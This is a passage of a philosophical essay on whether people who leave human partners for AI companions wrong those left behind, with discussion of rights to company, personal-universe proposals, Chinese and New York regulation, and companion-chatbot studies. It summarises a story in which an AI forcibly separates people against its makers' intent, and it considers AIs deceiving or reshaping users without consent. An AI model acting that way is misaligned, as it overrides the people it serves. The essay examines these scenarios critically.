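None of this establishes what people owe to someone who has no company. Brownlee (2013) argued in *A Human Right Against Social Deprivation* that everyone has a human right not to suffer a persistent lack of opportunities for decent human contact. Her clearest cases are prisoners in long-term solitary confinement and patients in quarantine, but the right also covers less organised isolation. Her later book, *Being Sure of Each Other* (2020), describes a painfully lonely older person who has enough money but whose friends have died and whose children are distant.

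The argument starts from what people need to be able to use their other rights. Children without adequate care may fail to learn to speak, and adults in long isolation can become depressed, hallucinate and injure themselves. People in that state can hardly exercise political rights or even look after their own survival. Brownlee concluded that protection from isolation, like food and physical security, is a right on which other rights depend. She also thought that nobody can forfeit it by behaving badly.

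Much of her evidence comes from prisons and neglected children, and Beth is far less isolated than that while she still has friends and colleagues. So the right would help Beth mainly if a great many people retreated to artificial partners and she lost her other company too.

The right also does not forbid Adam to isolate himself. Brownlee accepted that adults can reasonably choose isolation, as some monks and explorers do, just as people can fast without their right to food being violated. She also cited the political theorist Brian Barry's warning that withdrawal from a hostile society may be voluntary in name only. Some people who turn to artificial partners may have had very little human company to give up.

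The philosopher Stephanie Collins sets out the duties that go with the right in her review of Brownlee's *Being Sure of Each Other*. Brownlee assigns the main duties to governments, which should abandon isolated confinement where they can, provide places for people to meet and make sure that vulnerable people have company. Individuals should check that governments do this, and offer their own company to a common pool if others need it. They may also have to associate with people who are ill, grieving or very old when nobody else will. But they don't have to befriend anyone, and nobody has a right to a particular person's company or a particular kind of relationship.

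Collins suggests a version that requires more of individuals. She likes the principle that a right and its matching duty should have the same content, because people then know exactly what they can demand. Brownlee rejects this principle, but Collins thinks two duties would satisfy it. The first is to associate with a person who has nobody, if one can and no one else has offered. The second is to keep associating with one's present associates unless there is reason to believe they would have enough company otherwise.

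The duty to go on associating applies directly to Adam. He may leave the trio if Carl and Dora still have each other, and he may leave Beth if her friends will keep calling. If he is her last human contact, he must not cut off contact entirely, but even then he owes her little. Both philosophers think fairly regular brief chats can help meet the need for belonging, so Adam could do his duty by coming for coffee on Sundays, though that would restore very little of a marriage.

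The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose Beth has five friends who retreat one after another. On Collins's principle, the first four do nothing wrong, but the fifth has to stay in touch merely because the others left sooner.

Collins had reached a related conclusion on different grounds in "Duties to Make Friends" (2013). Some philosophers hold that people should do more for friends and family than for strangers because impartial moral principles favour such ties. Collins argued that the same principles also favour ties that do not yet exist, so people sometimes have a duty to act in ways, and adopt attitudes, that make new friendships more likely. Withdrawing from other people completely would conflict with this duty, but a man could satisfy it by keeping up a few human friendships, even if he never saw his wife.

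Hildebrand (2025), in *The problem of loneliness and the place of teleological action in friendship*, thinks that people exaggerate the drawbacks of company given out of duty. Someone may start visiting a lonely neighbour because he feels he should and continue because he likes her, and in ordinary friendships need and affection are hard to separate. This argument is persuasive for neighbours, but less so for a husband who has found an artificial partner he prefers to his wife.

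### Whether an artificial companion would do

If an artificial companion could satisfy the right, the technology Adam left for could also be the remedy. Brownlee's definition rules this out because it specifies human contact, but a definition cannot explain why the contact has to be human.

Some of her arguments allow that a machine might help. She cites the neuroscientist John Cacioppo, who treats loneliness as perceived isolation and has linked it to high blood pressure, depression and earlier death. If the perception causes the harm, an artificial companion that removed it might prevent much of that harm. Couto, in *A Right to Opportunities for Meaningful Relationships*, asks whether social rights ultimately protect basic interaction or meaningful relationships. An artificial companion is much more likely to provide basic interaction than a meaningful relationship.

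Other parts of Brownlee's theory are harder for an artificial companion to satisfy. She takes her account of belonging from the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary, who think that people need frequent, pleasant contact with a few others, within a lasting relationship in which each cares about the other's welfare. An artificial companion could easily provide the contact, but if it had no feelings, it could only act as if it cared about Beth's welfare.

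Brownlee also defends a right to support other people in return. *Social connection, interdependence and being sure of ourselves* (2022), an article on her book, describes this as her key insight. Beth could not exercise that right with an artificial companion, because nothing she did would make its life go better or worse. After a separation or a death, many people miss being useful to someone, often as a large part of the loss, and a machine without feelings could not meet that need however well it talked.

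So artificial companions could relieve some of the suffering that the right is meant to prevent, even though they wouldn't satisfy it. That relief may still matter a great deal to people with no alternative. A commenter on *Interpersonal Entanglement* asked whether those who lose out in the search for a mate are better off with a non-sentient lover or with none, and guessed that having none might be worse. Anyone judging a policy that protected Beth by keeping artificial partners from everyone would have to count these people too.

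### Society's duty and Adam's

Someone defending Adam could accept all of this and reply that Beth's right to company, if she has one, is a claim on society and not on Adam, just as a hungry person has a claim on the welfare system and not on a particular neighbour's dinner. Brownlee largely agrees. The right she defends implies a division of labour and creates no general duty to associate with any given isolated person. One of her examples is a village in Kenya that brought together 750 children who had lost their parents to AIDS and 250 older people who had lost their children. It gave both groups company without keeping anyone in a relationship they wanted to leave.

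But although a government can buy food for people, it cannot, as Collins points out, buy relationships that give them a sense of belonging. Only willing people can provide those, so each person who retreats completely leaves society less able to meet its duty. A claim against society is therefore partly a claim on its members, just as a right to welfare becomes a duty to pay taxes.

The comparison with taxes also shows how limited the claim is. Taxpayers owe a share of their income and can otherwise live as they like. Brownlee suggests that a state might ask people for community service that includes isolated people. Under such a scheme, Adam might owe an evening a month at a day centre and could spend the other evenings with his artificial partner. Beth would benefit only if she needed the day centre.

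Brownlee's views on leaving are stricter than this. In *Freedom of Association* (2015), she argues that the freedom to choose one's associates is less valuable than people think, and secondary to claims that protect basic social needs. In the book she suggests that a person who leaves a romantic relationship may sometimes act wrongly and have only a limited right to do so. Collins finds it strange to call a civil break-up a moral wrong, and most people would probably agree. But it is less strange when one partner has given up work, friends or a country for the other, as Mill's remarks about encouraging people to rely on a marriage imply.

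Beth may have a stronger claim against whoever supplied the artificial partner. In a passage quoted by the radio station WFHB, Brownlee includes among people's social rights a right "to be protected in our connections once they exist". This could mean protection against outsiders, such as a prison that forbids visits, though it cannot sensibly mean protection against a spouse's change of heart. A superintelligence that designs a partner to suit Adam better than any human could is also an outsider, and it has a great deal of influence on the marriage. The comparison with the prison is imperfect, because the superintelligence does not force Adam to leave. But Beth can still ask it to consider her before it makes the offer, which requires nothing of Adam.

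### One departure and a million

The losses to strangers raise a different problem, because they are small and spread across many people. Suppose that in a town of 10,000, each person who retreats deprives every other resident of one minute of pleasant company a year. Nobody would miss one minute, but if 3,000 people retreat, each of the remaining 7,000 loses 50 hours a year. Yet each person who left can truthfully say that they took no more than a minute a year from anyone.

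Derek Parfit attacked this excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. No torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, but together they cause agony, and Parfit thought each of them acts wrongly. In the town, other people lose about 167 hours a year in total to one retreat, and spreading that loss over thousands of them does not make it trivial.

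Even so, the gains add up as well as the losses, so the total loss alone does not show that retreat is bad on balance. If Adam gains more from his retreat than everyone else loses, and every later retreat has the same gains and losses, then a million retreats are better than none. The cumulative argument works only if the harm grows faster than the number of people who retreat. Suppose that each person who retreats gains 10 units, and that when *n* people retreat, the others lose *n*²/100 units in total.

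| People who retreat | Total gain | Total loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 9.99 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 1,200 | 12,000 | 14,400 | −2,400 |

The balance is best at 500. After that, each retreat harms others more than it benefits the person who leaves, but that person still gains 10 and has no selfish reason to stay. The numbers are invented, but losses could well accelerate like this. A choir of 24 that needs 20 singers can lose four of them and carry on. If a fifth leaves, the other 19 lose their choir. If six leave, none of them could have saved it by staying while the other five left.

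Brownlee asks in her book what would happen if everyone associated however they liked. An objection based on that question alone would also rule out harmless choices. If everyone became a nun, there would be no next generation, but a few nuns do no harm, and Brownlee does not object to them. The harm depends on how many people retreat, and Adam may not know whether he is the tenth person to leave or the thousandth.

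Collins's other suggestion fits this uncertainty quite well. She thinks that staying in touch may be a social norm, which people have reason to follow only while most others do, and that the moral duty is to help create and maintain the norm. The last friend still keeping in touch would then not have to exhaust herself doing it alone. Unfortunately, people would also lose their reason to stay in touch once so many had retreated that those left behind needed company most, and would have only the harder duty to rebuild the norm.

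Adam might excuse his retreat on the ground that one person makes no difference, but a superintelligence that offers ideal partners to everyone could not, because it decides about all the retreats at once and could predict roughly how many people would accept. It would be responsible for the whole of any loss, even if no user were responsible for more than a minute of it. This seems to be the best argument for counting those left behind, and it gives some standing to strangers as well as to Beth. The AI need not refuse Adam, however, since the benefits of the offer may outweigh the losses.

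Roman Leventov applied similar reasoning to existing companies in a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, "AI romantic partners will harm society if they go unregulated". He feared that births would fall further if many people under 30 adopted AI partners. He accepted that financial insecurity, stress and pollution also reduce births, but thought these were much harder and more expensive to fix, whereas governments could still regulate AI partners cheaply.

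A commenter replied that the regulation might cost little but still lacked a good enough reason, unless AI partners harmed the people who used them. The commenter thought society should not push people into having children they do not want, but should ask whether everyone who wants children can have them, and whether AI partners would leave more people unable to. This is a better question than whether the birth rate falls, because it separates couples who are happily childless from someone like Beth, who wanted children with Adam. But it undermines the commenter's condition that AI partners must harm their users to justify regulation, because if they did leave many people without the children they wanted, that would be a reason to act even if every user was delighted.

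Leventov answered that companies and governments shape what people want. Companies do so from the time toddlers start watching videos on tablets, and governments do so by, for example, restricting the marketing of nicotine. He thought it inconsistent to keep the state out of personal relationships while letting companies change what people want from those relationships. That is a reasonable argument for rules about how companies design and advertise artificial partners. It gives less support for counting Beth's wishes, because it shows at most that Adam's wish to leave may not be entirely his own. Her wish for a lifelong marriage was shaped by others too, since churches, families and governments have encouraged such marriages for centuries.

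## The view that the conflict can be avoided

Both views so far assume that Adam and Beth cannot both have what they want. Some writers on AI think a superintelligence could avoid this conflict. It might give each person a separate world, where nobody's wishes obstruct anyone else's. Or it might leave people in one world and repair what drives them apart, or make up for the damage when they part anyway.

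### A universe for each person

In *Personal Universes*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) divides the task of aligning an AI with humanity into three parts: finding out what each person values, combining the results, and building a system that acts on them. He assumes the first part is solved and sets the third aside. He thinks it is probably impossible to combine people's values without sacrificing someone's interests, so he proposes giving each person a simulated universe instead. A superintelligence would run each universe and keep adjusting it to that person's own extrapolated volition. People could be kings or face danger if they wanted to. The other inhabitants, like Adam's partner, would act like people but feel nothing.

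The proposal assumes that Adam's satisfaction depends only on his world and Beth's only on hers. The AI can then make each as high as possible without weighing one against the other. But if Beth wants the real Adam in her world, her satisfaction depends on Adam's world too, because he can't live in both. If Adam would score 10 in his own world and 6 with Beth, while Beth would score 10 with Adam and 7 with the best available substitute, no arrangement gives them both 10.

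Yampolskiy quotes the writer Daniel Faggella, who argues that complete freedom in the physical world would threaten other people's freedom, whereas in a virtual world it need not affect them at all. A virtual world would let someone build a castle without taking his neighbour's land, but if he leaves for that world, his absence still affects the neighbours who miss him.

This view implies that the people left behind would get satisfying partners too. Beth would have a universe of her own, with a husband who suited her as well as Adam's new partner suits him. Carl and Dora would have a third player. This solution works quite well for strangers. The woman who would have met Adam after an ordinary divorce never knew him, so she has no reason to want him in particular, though she may still want a partner who has feelings. The town would have little need for a blood donor if robots looked after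 everyone's body, as Yampolskiy suggests.

Yampolskiy claims that his arrangement is strictly better for every possible agent, except those who value other agents' getting less of what they want. That exception fits a sadist or an envious neighbour, but it doesn't cover Beth, who would be delighted if Adam had everything he wanted, provided he wanted to come home. Yet the arrangement isn't better for her than her marriage was. The exception must therefore also include anyone who wants something from a particular real person, which is probably most people with a family.

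He does allow people to share a universe if they can agree on values that satisfy them all. The shared universe would suit each of them less well, so he thinks it important that they have a "divorce" option. A couple could stay together if both wanted to, but Adam could leave whenever he liked, which is roughly the legal freedom Mill would have given him. Personal universes therefore settle the conflict between Adam and Beth in Adam's favour, with a substitute for Beth, rather than avoiding it. Yudkowsky's objection to starting from individual volitions, that nobody could later revise the rules, also applies.

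### Whether anyone else will do

How much Beth still loses depends on how good a substitute can be. Nozick, in the same book as his experience machine, observed that people may come to love someone because of that person's characteristics, but they then love the person. Their love does not transfer to somebody else who has the same characteristics, or even has them to a greater degree. The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues in "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003) that this is because people's reason to love a spouse or friend is the relationship itself, including its history. A stranger with Adam's sense of humour has no such history with Beth.

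Different substitutes would restore different parts of what she has lost.

| What Beth receives | Does it care about her? | Does it share her past? | Is it Adam? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new human partner | Yes, if things go well | No | No |
| An artificial partner without feelings | No | No | No |
| An imitation of Adam without feelings | No | It can talk about it | No |
| A conscious copy of Adam | Yes, if it still loves her | It remembers it | Philosophers disagree |

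Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be desirable for users to forget that they are in a simulation, so that their surroundings do not come to feel unreal. Beth could then wake up beside an unfeeling imitation of Adam and believe that he had never left. She would not suffer, but she would not have what she wanted, which was to live with Adam. She might reasonably choose the deception over years of grief, but an AI that chose it for her would be treating her pain as her only loss.

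A conscious copy is a harder case. A copy of Adam as he is today would also want to leave, so the AI would have to alter it or use an earlier version. Yampolskiy mentions that emulations, or minds run as software, could start from snapshots of different points in a person's life. An Adam from ten years ago might be very happy to find Beth there, but he would know nothing of the ten years since, and he might tire of her as the first Adam did. He would also be a person with his own interests, whom the AI had created to replace someone else. The Adam who left might object strongly to somebody keeping an earlier version of him.

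In *Back to the Future*, a paper about undoing past suffering, Turchin assumes that personal identity has no stable basis and that a copy therefore equals the original. If so, Adam has both left and stayed, and Beth still has her husband. Many people would reject this assumption. Even if it is true, the two Adams lead different lives after the copying, and Beth might keep worrying about the one she can't see.

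However, Adam evidently did replace Beth, and many widows and widowers come to love someone new. The new spouse does not make the first one replaceable, but the bereaved person's life can be good again. So a substitute may greatly improve Beth's future even if it does very little to make up for what she has already lost, and the relative importance of the two will probably change over the years.

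### Excellent replacements for everybody

Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009) is about an AI that gives people substitute partners without asking them. Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell with the most beautiful woman he has ever met. A withered figure explains that it is an AI whose maker wished for people to be happy and added 107 precautions. It concluded that specially designed companions could make men and women happier than they could make each other. So it sent all the men to one place and all the women to another, very far away, and created companions for both. It also reversed Stephen's ageing and made lethal violence impossible.

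Stephen will not see his wife Helen or their daughter for a long time. The AI tells him that Helen will not stay faithful for the decades he would need to reach her, and that humankind will be considerably happier starting in about a week. One precaution requires the AI to die once 90% of humanity has asked it to. The figure has already reached 89.8%, and moments later the AI is gone, but its changes remain. Stephen walks out of the cell, says Helen's name and vomits on the grass of Mars.

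His new companion is better than an artificial partner, as the term is used here, because she is conscious and feels sorry for him, but he still wants Helen. If his reaction is believable, even an excellent replacement leaves a serious loss.

But the story differs from Beth's case in several ways. The AI moved everyone by force and separated Stephen from his child, and neither he nor Helen wanted to part. Under Yampolskiy's scheme, they would have shared a universe. Beth is like Stephen only in that she has lost the particular person she wanted, and in her case the decision was Adam's own. So the story supports the claim that her loss is real, but it does little to show whether she may prevent it.

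It is also fiction, and not every reader reacted as Stephen did. In the comments, Yudkowsky remarked on how many people thought the scenario was good enough, or even an amazing improvement. One commenter wondered whether women would be as quick to defend a version in which Helen woke up beside her own designed companion.

The timing of the vote matters too. Nearly 90% of people ask for the AI's death on the first day, but many of them might be grateful ten years later. This is a problem for anyone who defends a replacement on the grounds that people eventually become content with it, since the replacement helped to produce that contentment. CEV would at least avoid the failure of the AI in the story, which admits to knowing how people would have wished its maker to program it, had they understood the consequences, but was built to pursue their happiness and does not care. A system that followed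 extrapolated volition would have to act on those wishes.

### ELYSIUM and the wish to reach into other worlds

Roko (2024), in *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, proposed a scheme like Yampolskiy's, except that the separate worlds need not be simulations. Each person would have an AI advocate, which would build a utopia to fit that person's extrapolated volition. Baseline rules in every utopia would forbid unwanted torture, even where the torturer enjoys it, and stop people from using their utopias as weapons. Any new mind would have to consent enthusiastically to its own creation.

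Cederborg argued in the comments that these rules would not protect Steve, his stand-in for any individual. Suppose that Bob wishes nobody any harm but thinks an ethical AI must punish heretics. Steve is a heretic, so Bob's advocate finds a way to hurt him without breaking any of the rules. It designs OldSteve, a version of Steve as he might have become in other circumstances. OldSteve believes he has a duty to exist, so he consents enthusiastically. He then suffers horribly because of how his own mind works, so nobody is torturing him. Steve is horrified because he regards OldSteve as in some sense himself.

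Roko first suggested that the AIs enforcing the rules could be as powerful as the advocates, but Cederborg had already assumed perfect enforcement. Roko also thought that AI-assisted negotiation could produce better rules at the outset, and that distance would prevent most trouble, since people who live very far apart seldom pursue one another. Cederborg replied that closing one loophole would not help much, because an advocate cleverer than the people who wrote the rules would find others. He would rather not create an AI that wants to hurt Steve in the first place.

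Cederborg seems to be right that distance does not remove preferences about other people. The same gap exists even when nobody suffers. For example, if Beth's advocate made a loving copy of the younger Adam, Adam would have had no say in what happened to a version of himself.

One of Roko's further suggestions was that when somebody spends resources on a computation, anybody else may stop it by surrendering an equal amount, and both amounts are destroyed. Suppose Adam and Beth have 100 units each and running his artificial partner takes 5. Beth could give up 5 units to stop the partner from running, and Adam would lose 5 as well. If he kept trying and she kept blocking him, neither would have anything left after twenty rounds. Roko thought such losses would push people to negotiate. But at best Beth would gain a veto over Adam's partner, which would not by itself bring him home.

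Cederborg pointed out that the mechanism gives great power to people who need little. If everyone had an equal share, a 55% majority could spend 45% of all resources to destroy the 45% held by everyone else, and live on the remaining 10%. Roko replied that the system should forbid threats, as states forbid protection rackets. That would not stop people who carried out the destruction without threatening anyone.

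The other suggestion was a "cosmic block", which would let a person hide their existence from some or all other utopias. Roko said that Bob's advocate should not be able to want anything for Steve, or even know that he exists, and that it should ignore Bob's preferences about most specific people. When pressed, he described the block as deleting one person from the other's memory. If Adam blocked Beth, she would stop missing him because she would no longer know that she had been married.

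Cederborg noted that to stop a clever AI from reconstructing the blocked person, the system would also have to erase every conversation about them. Two friends might then no longer know why they had once almost stopped speaking. Beth would lose her knowledge of Adam and, with it, most of her adult life. She would also become a poor subject for extrapolation, since the AI would be working out what she would want if she knew more after removing much of what she already knew.

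Roko admitted that he had no fully satisfactory answer to people who want a say over one another's utopias. He thought that people care less about what the whole universe is like than about having a place of their own, and that most conflicts can be turned into bargaining over money or other general resources, though the rest could get messy. Beth's wish is among the rest. It concerns one man, and ELYSIUM can only ignore the wish, put a price on it or delete it.

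Another commenter expected that hardly anyone would choose to spend long periods with ordinary humans once they could have people made specially for them. If so, Beth would soon lose interest in Adam too, and the conflict would disappear. That may happen, but if the prediction is wrong about Beth, it does nothing to help her.

### Changing what people want

The AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" separates the sexes because, it says, their desires are too far apart to reconcile without altering their minds, which its maker had forbidden. In *Interpersonal Entanglement*, Yudkowsky preferred slight alterations. He was willing to bet that a few nudges to both sexes' behaviour or desires could solve 90% of the needless frustration in relationships for large parts of the population. He wrote that the distributions of how often men and women want sex do not match, and that many other desires show the same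 gap. He wanted to bring the distributions closer together without making them identical, because he thought that loving someone who is not tailored to one's desires is part of what makes love interesting.

His wording makes clear that the 90% is a guess. Even if it is right, it concerns the frustrations that push people out of relationships, and Adam may not have been frustrated. He left because an artificial partner was funnier and more patient. Nudges could keep some couples from drifting apart, but they would help less against artificial partners that keep improving, unless the nudges also kept growing, in which case they would no longer be small.

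In a comment, Yudkowsky imagined how people might agree on the changes. A parliament of extrapolated selves would negotiate for each sex. Both sides would accept that men should become better at reading women's minds. Since this mainly satisfies women's wishes, the men would ask in return that the gap in sexual desire be closed more by increasing women's desire than by decreasing men's.

One commenter asked what would happen to people who flatly refused. They would either benefit from everyone else's changes without contributing, or have to be forced. Another said that "psychological nudges" was a euphemism for modifying people's brains. Someone later replied that learning a language modifies the brain too, and suggested that Yudkowsky's nudges were closer to learning than to a lobotomy. He probably meant them that way, but a person might refuse even a small change.

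This raises the question of consent again, and more acutely. If Adam wishes he still loved Beth, an AI that helped him do so would be acting on his volition, much as it would if it helped Fred outgrow his hatred. If Adam has no such wish, changing him is arguably worse than locking the front door, because a man kept at home by force at least still knows that he wants to leave. Even if his extrapolated self had voted for the change in parliament, that would not be enough, because the AI would be changing the desires of the actual Adam.

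The AI could change Beth instead, by easing her longing for Adam. Many people in her position would gladly accept that, but others regard grief as part of having loved someone and would not want it cut short. If she asks for help, the change would relieve much of her suffering, though it would not restore the marriage. If the AI does it without asking her so that Adam can leave with a clear conscience, it puts his interests ahead of hers.

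### Matchmaking

Commenters on the same essay proposed less intrusive alternatives. One argued that anyone who can build an ideal artificial partner can also build an AI that gives dating advice, and another suggested a matchmaking AI. A third thought that artificial partners could teach shy men how to deal with women and so help them form human relationships.

In 1962, David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a procedure for matching the members of two groups. Members of one group propose in order of preference, and members of the other keep their best offer so far and reject the rest. When the proposals end, no two people would both prefer each other to the partners they have. An AI that knew everyone well could run a similar procedure while sparing people the embarrassment of proposing and being rejected.

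Introducing compatible people to each other would help Edwin, whom Grace turned down, if there is a woman who would like him but whom he would otherwise never meet. It would also keep some people from turning to artificial partners, since not everyone who does so has had the chance of a human one. Introductions don't change anyone's desires, so people need only agree to be introduced.

The procedure cannot match someone who doesn't want a match. If Adam ranks his artificial partner above every woman, he makes no proposals and accepts none. Yudkowsky remarked that everyone probably has a soulmate somewhere if one ignores the competition, but the procedure has to take competition into account. It can only pair people who are still looking, and each person who leaves for an artificial partner reduces their number by one. It does for Beth what a good friend might, by finding her someone to meet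 when she is ready.

### Paying the people left behind

Compensation works best for losses that money or services can replace. A levy on suppliers of artificial partners could pay for drivers to take neighbours to hospital, and for choirs, clubs and day centres. This would especially suit the strangers, since each has lost too little to claim individually. Carl and Dora could use compensation to hire a musician for the trio, but it would not replace an old friend.

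For Beth it is difficult even to say what full compensation would be. Suppose she has savings of $50,000 and would give all of it to keep Adam, but would not agree to his leaving for less than $1 million. Both figures are honest measures of her loss. The smaller one is natural if Adam has the right to go, because she would have to buy his staying, and the larger one if she has the right to keep him. One therefore has to decide who has the right before one can calculate the payment, and that was the original dispute. (What compensation does to the sum of gains and losses is a matter for the rules of aggregation.)

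It also matters who pays. If Adam does, he has to pay to leave, and a large payment would trap poor people in marriages that rich people could leave. If the supplier pays, it will probably raise its prices, so all users will share the cost, including those who left nobody. A superintelligence that supplied the partners itself would not have to charge anyone and could give Beth a larger share of what it provides.

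In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished between a property rule, under which nobody may take what is yours unless you agree to the price, and a liability rule, under which others may take it if they pay what a court decides. Compensating Beth would follow a liability rule. It would not change her desires or Adam's, but nobody would ask whether she accepts the exchange. Not asking is defensible, since requiring her consent would give her a veto, but she would still have reason to resent being told that compensation settles the matter.

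### Rules for suppliers

Governments can also regulate suppliers without restricting users. In April 2026, five Chinese government agencies issued Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services, which came into force on 15 July. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating and offer the public continuing emotional interaction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the effect of the earlier draft would depend on whether it covered only companions or nearly all chatbots. The issued version added the word "continuing" to the draft's definition, which suggests the narrower reading.

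The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. It also prohibited services that damage relationships between people. Providers could not simulate the relatives of elderly users, so they could not have given an elderly Beth an imitation of Adam. Article 10 of the final Measures appears to keep the rule on design goals. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* describes that article as a design requirement.

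The lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, read China's recent rules as a response to the spill-over effects of human-like AI on people's minds, behaviour and social relationships. "Spill-over" is close to what economists mean by an externality. But most of the duties protect the user. According to Digital Policy Alert, providers must promptly identify and respond to risks to users and offer a convenient way to exit. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) also lists measures against addiction and stronger protection for minors and the elderly.

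New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires much less. A company must tell users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours if it continues, that they are not communicating with a human. It must also have a procedure for responding when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The law does not mention users replacing human companionship with AI. Adam already knows that his partner is a machine, so he would learn nothing new from the reminders.

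| | China | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing human company | Forbidden as a design goal in the draft, and apparently in the final Measures | Not mentioned |
| Main protection for users | Checks for risk, measures against addiction, an easy exit | Regular reminders that the companion is not human, a procedure for suicidal users |
| Remedy for a deserted spouse or friend | None apparent | None |

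A ban on aiming to replace human company would cover Beth's loss if the supplier had designed the partner to turn Adam against her, for example by making it sulk whenever he mentioned his wife. It would not cover her loss if the supplier had made the partner as good as it could, without aiming to replace anybody, and Adam preferred it. To protect Beth in that case too, a rule would have to be based on effects rather than purposes. The simplest way to comply would be to make artificial partners worse, which would also affect the people who have no one else.

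Such rules raise less of a consent problem than nudges do, because they mostly stop companies from changing what Adam wants, and he is still free to want an artificial partner. But so far they give Beth no part in the decision. The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, want China to add an early risk assessment and to consider users' mental condition when deciding who needs special protection. It would be sensible for an assessment before launch to cover spouses and friends too, because Adam may already prefer the artificial partner by the time Beth finds out about it.

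## Do artificial partners displace human company?

A pre-launch assessment would have to estimate how much human company a new artificial partner would displace. If Adam spends his evenings with a chatbot, Beth loses only the evenings he would otherwise have spent with her, and she loses nothing if he would have watched television alone. The harms to friends, strangers and towns also depend on whether users see less of other people than they would have without the artificial partner.

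### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a survey of 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and a follow-up survey of 439 of them about a year later. At the follow-up, those who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with other people had lower well-being.

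The researchers measured involvement with chatbots by how large a part they played in someone's daily life, how far they served as companions, and how much the person confided in them. The standardised associations between these three measures and human contact were −0.17, −0.14 and −0.15, respectively. The first figure means that a person one standard deviation above average on the first measure was 0.17 standard deviations below average in human contact, after adjustment for age, gender, relationship status and time on the service. Converting that to minutes requires a guess about how widely the answers about human contact varied. If they varied about as much as the answers about time spent with chatbots, which used the same six-point scale, the difference is roughly fifteen minutes a day for someone who spends about two hours a day with other people.

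The study measured contact with a single question, in which participants estimated how much time per day they had spent with others in person over the past week, from less than ten minutes to more than three hours. This included time with colleagues and classmates but not phone calls. Because the scale stops at three hours, a man who cut his time with his wife from eight hours a day to four would have given the same answer before and after.

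A more serious problem is that the researchers asked this question only at the follow-up of the year-long study, so they could not tell whether anybody's human contact had changed. They found the link that matters to Beth by comparing the answers with chatbot use at the same date. People may have seen less of others because they used chatbots, or used chatbots because they saw less of others.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that lower human contact mainly explains why heavier users had lower well-being, but in their own estimates, taken at face value, it accounts for less than a third of the association. The path through human contact accounts for about −0.02, and the remaining association is −0.05 or −0.06. The remainder is not statistically significant, but that does not show it is zero.

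The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the survey platform. Heavy users were less likely to return, and unhappy people were more likely to. The researchers corrected for such differences where they could observe them. Of the 439 who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether, so any retreat into chatbots is often temporary.

### Displacement, complement and selection

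Three hypotheses could explain how artificial partners and human contact are related. The first is displacement, in which the artificial partner takes up time the user would have spent with other people, or satisfies the need that would have led the user to seek them out. The second is complement, in which the artificial partner leaves human contact unchanged or increases it, for instance by giving a shy person practice. The third is selection, in which people who already have little human company are more likely to take up an artificial partner, and doing so does not change how much company they have.

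Selection alone can produce a large gap between users and non-users in the time they spend with other people. Suppose a town has 100 sociable people, who spend three hours a day with others, and 100 solitary people, who spend one. Artificial partners attract 20 of the sociable people and 60 of the solitary ones, and nobody's time with others changes. The average user then spends an hour and a half a day with others, and the average non-user spends two hours and twenty minutes. A survey would show a fifty-minute gap, even though the artificial partners caused none of it.

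The hypotheses do make different predictions about what happens when something other than the user's own choice decides who has an artificial partner.

| | Human contact before starting | If a lottery gives some people an artificial partner | If users lose their artificial partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Need not differ from other people's | Winners see less of other people | Contact recovers, at least partly |
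| Complement | Need not differ from other people's | Winners see as much of other people, or more | Contact stays the same or falls |
| Selection | Already lower | No difference | No difference |

Artificial partners can both attract people who are already isolated and isolate them further. A man may take up a chatbot because he has only two friends, and then stop seeing them. A rise in human contact among some users may also offset a fall among others. For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language community who were in romantic relationships with AI. They concluded that the AI intensifies whatever emotional state the user brings to it, with good effects for some and bad effects for others. If they are right, an average effect near zero could hide a number of users who are withdrawing from other people.

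### The randomized trials

A randomized trial removes self-selection by assigning chatbot use at random. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Of these, 155 finished.

The Replika and word-game groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in "social health", which was measured by a questionnaire about things like belonging to a community and enjoying activities with other people. They also did not differ in how they thought their daily task had affected their relationships with family and friends. The Replika group did report a stronger wish for company on days 7 and 14, scoring about 1.95 on a five-point scale against about 1.5 for the word-game group, but this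 difference was gone by day 21.

That temporary difference is weak evidence against one version of displacement, in which talking to a chatbot satisfies people's desire for company. The questions were about wanting or needing someone to talk to, support or company, so a higher score could come from feeling worse as easily as from feeling sociable. People who want company also may not seek it out, and none of the trial's main measures counted the hours they spent with others.

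The trial was also small, and participants used the companion for only ten minutes a day over three weeks, or three and a half hours in total. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed an effect as modest as the association in the Character.AI study. The participants also talked to a companion because the researchers paid them to, not because they had sought one out.

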